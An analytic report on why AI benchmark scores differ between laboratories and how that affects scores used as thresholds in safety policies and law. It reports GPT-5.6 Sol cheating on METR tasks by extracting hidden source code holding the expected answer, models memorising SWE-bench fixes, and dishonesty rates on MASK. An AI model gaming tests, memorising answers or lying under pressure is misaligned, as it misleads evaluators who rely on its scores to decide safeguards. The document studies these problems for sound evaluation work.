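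If two laboratories use the same faulty answer key, their scores will agree, but correcting the key makes their new scores incomparable with the old ones. A rule therefore has to specify the edition of the test and what happens to the threshold when a corrected edition appears.

Errors in the answer key also distort judgments about a model's confidence. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An agent that solved a task and was sure of it looked overconfident when the faulty key marked it wrong. After the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

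Statistics can help locate such errors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) describes a method that estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of many models. NIST, the American standards institute, tried it on 22 models and three tests. If strong models consistently miss a question that its writer labelled easy, someone should check the answer key. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for models. Wrong labels could explain that, but so could a real difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for models, so an expert still has to read the suspicious questions.

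### Practice with the questions or with their format

A model's score can rise because its training data included leaked test questions or, legitimately, many other multiple-choice questions. The International Network warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents *or formats* may do better on it than they would on unseen material.

In Hugging Face's table, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26% when it had to pick a letter, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Training such a model further to express what it already knows as a letter could raise its score by several points without adding to its knowledge. A newer model that has had this training would look more capable than an older one that hasn't, and that difference alone might put them on opposite sides of a threshold.

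Keeping the questions secret protects against memorised answers. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on unreleased data, beginning with models that handle both images and text, in fields such as genomics and public safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that organisations can submit a set of questions or a model, and NIST runs the tests with common scoring. This also removes score differences caused by different evaluation software. But secrecy doesn't prevent developers from training on similar questions, and outsiders can't check a secret answer key for errors.

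### Different answers from an unchanged model

A finished model's answers can differ from one run to the next, even though its weights don't change. Evaluators often sample the model's tokens partly at random, but some variation remains even at temperature 0, as it did when Grynets and colleagues used a model to judge database code.

The International Network attributes part of the remaining variation to batching. A company that runs a model for many customers processes several requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. As in MLPerf's training runs, rounding then makes the results differ slightly. This affects the output only when two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. The model may then choose the other token, which can change the rest of its answer.

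Long answers give such ties more opportunities to arise. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to a tie to change, a model that writes a single letter would have a 0.01% chance of giving a different answer. A model that first reasons through 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of its text changing somewhere. Most of these changes probably don't affect the final answer, but current reasoning models are much more exposed to them than LLaMA was in 2023.

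Run-to-run variation matters most on small tests. The two papers of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that always solves 10 of them, never solves another 10, and has an even chance on each of the other 10 would average 50%, but its single-run scores would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If two laboratories each ran the test once on this model, their scores would differ by at least 10 points about a quarter of the time. Averaging 16 runs would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

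The model behind a given name can also change. According to the International Network, providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or with its weights rounded to fewer digits, which can noticeably change its capabilities. Faults in the software that runs a model can lower its scores without anyone noticing. Companies also change the models behind their services over time, according to Latent Space, so a test repeated a few months later may be measuring a different model. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by testing a fixed copy of the weights on its own machines, but would then have to make sure it set the model up properly.

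### Shared software and its limits

After the dispute over LLaMA, Hugging Face concluded that open, standardised programs are the best way to make scores comparable. EleutherAI's harness is the best-known example. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes how the harness's developers tried to record what experienced evaluators knew but had seldom published, and to build it into newer versions. Two laboratories that use the same version with the same settings avoid most differences in prompts and scoring.

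Sharing a program doesn't make its method right. In early 2023, everyone who used the harness could have agreed that LLaMA-65B scored 49%. Hugging Face considered choosing the method with the highest average score, to bring out as much ability as possible, and thought that this would be the original code. In Hugging Face's own figures, HELM is slightly ahead, with an average of 42.6% over the eight models against 42.3% for the original code. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four answer letters helps weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply.

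*BetterBench* (2024) gives test developers 46 quality criteria and a checklist of minimum requirements. Grynets and colleagues went further by writing software that fixes the test plan before the run and blocks comparisons between values measured under different conditions. In 2023, such software would have blocked the comparison between Meta's MMLU score and the leaderboard's, but it could not have determined which score a threshold should use.

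### Repeated runs and error bars

The first section described two ways to read a percentage threshold. NIST's statistical report calls accuracy on the questions in the file *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on all questions of that kind *generalised accuracy*. Repeated runs affect the two differently.

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting question i right in one run, n the number of questions and R the number of runs. Two kinds of noise can then affect the average score:

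run noise = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (n × R)

question noise = (variance of pᵢ between questions) / n

The standard error of benchmark accuracy is the square root of the run noise alone. For generalised accuracy, it is the square root of the sum. The table gives the standard errors on a 200-question test for two models that both average 50%. The steady model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half, while the erratic one has an even chance on each:

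| Model | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalised accuracy, 1 run | Generalised accuracy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Erratic | 3.5 points | 1.1 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |

More runs reduce the uncertainty for the erratic model, but only more questions would reduce it for the steady one. After one run, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of 3.5 points for both models. That is too much for the steady model's benchmark accuracy, and NIST found that this simple method gave needlessly wide intervals for that quantity.

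Real tests lie between these extremes. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on a given question varied less between runs for the table problems, so extra runs would improve the precision of the logic score more.

NIST's difficulty-based method can narrow the intervals for generalised accuracy further, but it needs more assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Unless the rule specifies which measure to use, a developer close to the threshold could pick whichever suits it.

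### What the 2026 guidance leaves undecided

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of practices for testing language models automatically, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Evaluators should define what they want to measure, choose and run a test, then analyse and report the results. Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, under the draft, evaluators should also report standard errors or confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what the test covers.

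In its July document, which builds on this draft, the International Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version, the prompt templates and the scoring settings. If such records had been available for both Meta's figure and the leaderboard's, users in 2023 could have compared them to find the cause of the 15-point gap. The Network also recommends checking a few questions first to see whether the results roughly match the developer's published ones. This check would have revealed the gap before the leaderboard went online.

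Neither document explains how to judge a model from its score. The International Network explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope and calls it an open question which practices an evaluator with little money should give up first. The NIST draft, as the Princeton researchers quote it, acknowledges that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance and report LLaMA-65B's score as 48.8%, plus or minus 0.8 points, while another who followed it just as carefully reports a score 15 points away.

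The Princeton researchers suggest running each task several times (they used five runs), deliberately varying the prompts and conditions, and reporting how much the results change. That would measure a difference between laboratories that is otherwise unknown. The rule would still have to specify which result counts. LLaMA-65B would have been above 60% in 2023 if the rule took the highest score from an agreed list of methods, but below 60% if it took the average of the three programs, which was 58.7%.

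## Agent benchmarks: scaffolds, machine resources and scoring rules

Agent benchmarks require a model to carry out a task, such as repairing a program, that may take hundreds of steps, whereas MMLU only requires it to pick one of four letters. A control program called the scaffold describes the task and the available tools to the model, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results until the model submits its work or runs out of time or tokens. In Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, each task consists of an instruction, a prepared computing environment and a script that checks the result. Epoch AI explains that its scores apply to a model and scaffold together, because the scaffold can make a large difference.

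The score also depends on the token budget, the computer and the checking script, so two laboratories that choose these differently can disagree about whether the same model meets a threshold.

### What the model remembers between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares how efficiently a model and human players use their moves. In early 2026 the best models scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, which puzzled its developer because the model had finished a Pokémon game.

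OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's low original score to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

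In September, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

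| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Effort hardly changes the Provider Adapter score, but it changes the Standard score by up to 45 points. Astra scores twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

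At every effort setting, Astra would miss any threshold between 63% and 96% with the Standard harness and pass it with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize treats the Standard scores as comparable, so the like-for-like improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many news reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, including the launch coverage that TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected.

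The Standard harness, like a uniform prompt on MMLU, may underestimate what a model can do for its users, since OpenAI's own products retain reasoning and use compaction. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the best Standard run. But an evaluator who relies on a provider's settings has to trust the provider to offer good ones. OpenAI looked for better settings because its scores were embarrassingly low. It would have had less reason to look if a high score had triggered burdensome safeguards. A rule could require evaluators to test the model with at least the context management that its customers get.

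In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote a path-finding program for a maze game. ARC Prize says that such results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, and that the human testers had no code interpreter. "Human level" is also ambiguous. People can solve every game, but the score counts efficiency as well, and OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

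### Memory limits and crashed programs

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. Each task specifies how much memory and processor capacity the agent should have, but the software that runs the tasks requires both an amount to reserve for the agent and a limit at which to shut it down. Anthropic had used the specified figure for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's computing provider tolerated such spikes.

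Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. It gives these results for three of them:

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

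Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the agents that crashed were failing anyway. Removing the limit prevented few further crashes but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before they write any code for the task, while a model that does the mathematics with Python's standard library can succeed. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use few resources to agents that make good use of resource-intensive tools.

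An agent that scores 52% with strict resource limits might score 58% without them, crossing a 55% threshold with no change to the model. This six-point shift is about as large as the guard band for a 200-question test. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. Anthropic gave the agent up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points.

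Anthropic recommends specifying both limits for every task, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two limits are "within noise of each other". That criterion is too weak for a threshold, because a small experiment is so noisy that almost any pair of limits would pass, and a p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that there is no effect. The evaluator should instead show that the difference between the two scores is smaller than a stated margin, such as one point.

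Even on identical machines, an agent's score varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports results from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two laboratories that each tested the same agent once would get scores at least 2 points apart about a third of the time.

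Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and now give agents eight hours for every task. They also introduced three-part version numbers. If the first part changes, evaluators must rerun the agents; if the second changes, they must rescore the old runs; if the third changes, the old scores still hold. A threshold could specify a version number, but a new version may need a new percentage because the maintainers remove tasks that all the latest models solve every time. For example, if an agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks and two of the tasks it solved are removed, its score falls from 60% to 59.2%.

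### Tests that reject correct solutions

The script that checks an agent's work can also be wrong. SWE-bench takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to pass tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these problems, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

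- In 49 problems, the tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions.
- In 26 problems, the tests check for things the report doesn't ask for. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- The other 7 problems have miscellaneous flaws.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could solve them only by memorising answers or guessing what the tests require, a model that did neither could score at most 83.6%. It would have to solve 90% of the other 418 problems to reach a threshold of 75% (375 problems), and it could not reach a threshold of 85%.

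Some models seem to have memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one its reasoning included information about a later version of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. A model that solved 31 of the flawed problems from memory would need to solve only 82% of the sound ones to reach 75% overall.

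These figures are rough because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. It chose problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict but unlikely to find tests that accept bad repairs. A score could therefore understate or overstate a model's ability to repair software. A threshold of 80% on this benchmark may have been meant as "can do four-fifths of these repairs", but we can't tell from the audit which score would correspond to that.

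A legal threshold that names a benchmark could easily remain in force after the benchmark has fallen out of use. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well.

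### Cheating and the time horizon

METR measures agents in hours instead of percentages. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to carry out most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

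chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 1/2. An agent's chance of success can still vary between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

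The measure had been fairly stable when other conditions changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different evaluation software, and most new estimates fell within the old uncertainty ranges. But in June, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) considers a model to be cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

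| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds four times without cheating, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves out the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Drawing METR's curve through the two success rates gives horizons of about 10, 24 and 91 hours. The last two are longer than any task in the test, so they depend on the curve keeping the same shape beyond 16 hours.

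METR has the same problem with real data. It has too few long tasks to consider any horizon above 16 hours reliable, which rules out the two larger figures. Leaving out the runs with cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest range, but it assumes that every attempt with cheating would have failed if the model had worked honestly. METR therefore doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

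Under a rule that required safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold if cheating counts as failure, as it usually does, and above it under either of the other two treatments. A threshold of 16 hours would give the same verdicts, but the one that counts cheating as failure would be uncertain, because its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Its estimate of 11.3 hours is about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

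The usual rule of counting detected cheating as failure gives a low estimate of what the model can do honestly, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But that holds only if the reviewers caught every case, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts affects how often a model cheats, so the number of cases may also differ between laboratories. For a hacking threshold, finding a way around the test may itself be evidence of hacking ability.

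METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, not on its own measurement of the model. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### The same tests at several institutes

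The International Network had already tried testing agents jointly before its guidance on automated testing came out in July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced that the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and Australia were running the cybersecurity tests. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

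The three institutes first agreed on a common set-up for two openly available models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. The models had to find hidden strings of text by solving security puzzles, 40 from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They had ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each institute then varied different settings, so the exercise shows how much the settings matter but can't show how much the institutes' results would have differed with identical settings.

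Two changes to the prompt had these effects on average success in Intercode:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| With extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning and an example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

Model E would pass a threshold of 65% only with the original prompt, even though both changed prompts asked the models to reason more, which one might expect to help. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of the prompt, but an effect that isn't statistically significant can still change whether a model near the threshold passes.

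Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, had a clearer effect on Model E. Its average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and the highest setting, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings explain the difference. Model F could choose only from the 64 most probable tokens, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits, so a high temperature gave it more chances to pick an unlikely token. Two laboratories that both report a temperature of 1.15 may therefore be using quite different procedures. The report's list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, but the detailed results all point to Model E, so the list probably has the names swapped.

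Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench produced hardly any further successes, even though the model had used up the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Stronger models might make better use of extra tokens, so Seah and colleagues recommend finding the point of diminishing returns before choosing a limit.

Removing a tool also had little effect on Model F, because Python and the command line were still installed and the agents could run one from within the other. Banning a tool would require removing the underlying software as well.

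Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores further. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, both models failed all ten times, and at least one attempt failed because the agent couldn't download a file that was available online. In another, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Leaving out one puzzle that a model always fails would raise its score on 79 puzzles from 67.5% to 68.4%.

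The choice of scoring rule could matter far more than any of these settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others. All 45 count as solved if one success in ten attempts is enough, but none do if the agent has to succeed every time, so the two rules give scores 57 percentage points apart. For Model E, the difference is 49 points. The first rule suits an attacker who can keep trying, and the second suits a company that needs a reliable agent.

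The exercise also tested whether agents refuse to commit fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran these tests on two other models, A and B, in English and eight other languages, and institutes in several countries judged the results. A higher score means a safer agent. Two further language models also judged the results and disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human judges marked it as a failure, but the model judges sometimes marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. The model judges were usually more lenient than the human judges, though not in Mandarin Chinese. If a model judge disagreed on 15% of the tasks, always in the agent's favour, an agent that scored 46% with the human judges would score 61% with the model judge.

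People also disagreed, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In 2026, partly because of such disagreements, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran another joint test on how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

Canada's part of the report gives Model A's English score as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%. The report doesn't explain the gap, but the two countries may have treated tasks that nobody could judge differently. A score of 57.1% on the 156 English tasks means 89 passes. If France had left out eight tasks as impossible to judge, the same 89 passes would give 60.1%. With a threshold of 58%, the model would then fail in Canada and pass in France on the same runs.

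## Benchmark scores as triggers in company policies and in law

Most AI companies with a published safety policy have left benchmark scores out of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, nine of which set capability thresholds, mostly in words. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. Under such a policy, a benchmark score is one piece of evidence that someone at the company uses to judge whether a model fits the description. METR notes that Magic and xAI rely much more on numbers than most of the others.

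### Magic's 50% on LiveCodeBench

The AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, which develops AI models for programming, let the company postpone expensive tests for dangerous capabilities until its models came closer to the frontier. In the passages METR quotes, Magic commits to adding a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy if a model exceeds 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. It must do this before substantial further development or any public release. If it has no adequate evaluations by the time a model exceeds that score, it must halt development until they are ready. The engineers who run the benchmark must immediately inform the company's leadership and board.

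If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, Magic has to start checking whether the model is dangerous. People need to be able to agree on whether a model has reached that score, but LiveCodeBench keeps changing. Its maintainers regularly add problems from programming contests so that evaluators can use ones that appeared after a model's training data ends. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* lists 1,055 problems. METR's excerpt gives no dates for Magic's 50% threshold, so it could refer to the whole collection or to any part of it.

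The dates matter because developers train on the older problems. Together AI trained a coding model on 600 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to July 2024, and kept those from August 2024 to February 2025 for testing. Suppose a model trained this way solves 90% of those 600 problems and 40% of the other 455. Its score on the whole collection would be 68%, which would set off Magic's trigger, but its score on the later problems would be 40%, which would not. The 40% is the better estimate of how the model would do on a new problem.

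METR's template for developers behind the frontier, which supplied the fourfold trigger for new tests, shows how to state such a score. It lists the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8%, with the note "pass@1, 04/01/2024 – 06/01/2024". Pass@1 means that the model gets one attempt at each problem. The dates limit the test to two months of contests, or about 80 problems if Together AI's 600 problems in 15 months are typical. With 80 problems, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so 48.8% is too close to a 50% threshold to tell which side the model is on. A model has to score above 59% or below 41% to be clearly on one side.

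A longer window reduces the error but includes older problems, which the model is more likely to have seen. A window with fixed dates has the same problem after a year or two. Moving the window forward with each new model keeps the problems fresh, but a hard season of contests can lower the scores of every model tested that year. The best compromise is probably a moving window of fixed length, with an older model tested on the same problems to reveal any change in difficulty.

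The 50% figure also became outdated quickly. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports 67.87% for a model with only 14 billion parameters, on problems from August 2024 to May 2025. According to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52% in September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, though Stanford AIMS Lab still lists the benchmark as not saturated. These higher scores don't undermine Magic's rule, which has to trigger only once, but a law that used the same number to identify the most advanced models would now cover small ones as well.

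### xAI's limits and their removal

xAI, which develops the Grok models, first considered a limit on ability. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) suggested a threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, and noted that expert virologists average 22.1%. Its later models scored far higher. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives 28.7%, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives 54.5%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 67.4%.

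These scores don't prove that the models would have broken the draft rule. The draft describes questions with images, whereas xAI used only the text questions in 2025. The draft also introduces the threshold directly after a list of safeguards, so xAI may have meant it for a model that refuses dangerous questions, but the model cards report scores with the safeguards removed.

The framework that xAI (2025) published on August 20 limits behaviour instead. In the passages quoted by METR, xAI makes deployment conditional on two rates:

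- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions.
- Its dishonesty rate on MASK is below 1 in 2.

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. Applying the two limits raises the same difficulties as applying capability thresholds, although neither rate measures what a model *can* do. xAI (2025) kept both limits in its December revision.

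The dishonesty limit was soon in trouble. Six days after the August framework, xAI published the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, and Grok 4 Fast followed in September:

| Model and setting | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | no |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning and an honesty instruction | 21% | yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | no |
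| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning, with an honesty instruction | 54% | no |

xAI released both models. It explained that Grok Code Fast 1 was meant for programming, that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and that the result therefore raised no serious concerns. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the framework states the limit without any exception for a model's intended use. The objection is sound, and xAI itself acknowledges in the card that the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model. An exemption for coding models could have been reasonable, but xAI would have had to write it into the rule before it had the result.

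The same Grok 4 Fast weights can fall on either side of the limit, depending on whether the customer turns reasoning on. Since customers can choose either setting, a limit on the product should apply to the worse one. The honesty instruction is a line in the prompt that tells the model to answer truthfully. xAI says in one passage of the card that it has adopted this instruction for Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed prompt doesn't contain it, so a reader can't be certain which row describes the product. Sampling error matters less here. With 1,000 questions, a model must score below about 47.4% to be shown to be under 50%, and the 47% result is just below that.

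Because of how xAI counts lies, a model can also pass despite being more willing to lie than a model that fails. xAI divides the number of lies by the number of all questions, but a response can count as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict. A model that has consistent beliefs on 60% of the questions and lies on four-fifths of those scores 48% and passes. A model that has consistent beliefs on 90% and lies on two-thirds of those scores 60% and fails.

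A test of the 1-in-20 limit needs a set number of questions and a rule about whether to use *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI doesn't specify whether the limit applies with or without them. If a model refuses every question, the test needs at least 59 questions to show with 95% confidence that the model's answer rate is below 5%. On a 200-question test, the model can answer at most four. A model that meets the limit could still help an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

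xAI's current framework, effective June 30, 2026, no longer includes either limit. xAI (2026) now judges whether each risk is acceptable with a "margin of security" and bases its overall judgment on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This is a sensible way to use uncertain results, but outsiders can no longer compare a score with a published limit. In the August model card for Grok 4.6, xAI states that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge useful for both research and weapons), but the published framework gives no numbers for those thresholds.

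The same card reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, down from 47%, but xAI had changed the scoring so that responses in which the model is obviously playing a role no longer count as lies. The new scoring may well be a better measure. However, its effect on the older models' results is unknown, and it could account for most of the drop. A policy with a 50% limit would need a new limit for the new test.

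### Staying below every benchmark

METR's template gives a developer behind the frontier a simple way to show that it can skip the most expensive tests. Its models must score below a chosen limit on *every* benchmark in two lists, and the developer must not have trained them specially on chemical or biological data. The first list covers general ability, with MMLU, SimpleQA, MATH and HumanEval as examples. The second covers abilities more closely tied to particular dangers, with two tests on biology protocols, one on finding software vulnerabilities, and LiveCodeBench as a stand-in for AI research. METR leaves the limits blank and lists the scores of known models and human experts beside them as a guide.

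If a model reaches any one of the limits, the developer must run a fuller evaluation, with harder tasks and serious attempts to bring out the model's abilities. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results. If they can't rule out a hazardous capability, the developer must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment.

If a model must score low on every benchmark, each added test makes a false alarm more likely. The next table gives the chance that a model fails at least one test, assuming that each test has 200 questions and a 50% limit and that errors are independent. In the last column, the developer must prove that the model is below the 50% limit, which requires a score under 44%, the acceptance limit from the first section.

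| Number of tests | True score 45%, limit 50% | True score 40%, limit 50% | True score 40%, must score under 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 4 | 31% | 1% | 45% |
| 8 | 52% | 2% | 70% |
| 16 | 77% | 4% | 91% |

With the template's eight examples, a model whose true scores are five points below every limit would trigger a full evaluation about half the time. The last column shows that even if a model were ten points below all eight limits, its developer would usually fail to prove that it was below them. The developer could use longer tests, or accept that the rule works only for models far behind the frontier, as METR intended.

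The chance of the opposite error, missing a model that is over a limit, depends on how many limits the model exceeds. A model whose true score is 52% on all eight tests has practically no chance of scoring below 50% on every one. But if its true score is 52% on the hacking test and very low on the rest, the rule misses it about a quarter of the time, because only one test can catch it. Adding more tests of other abilities doesn't help. The rule is therefore better at catching models that are good at everything than specialists, which may be why METR added the separate condition about biological training data.

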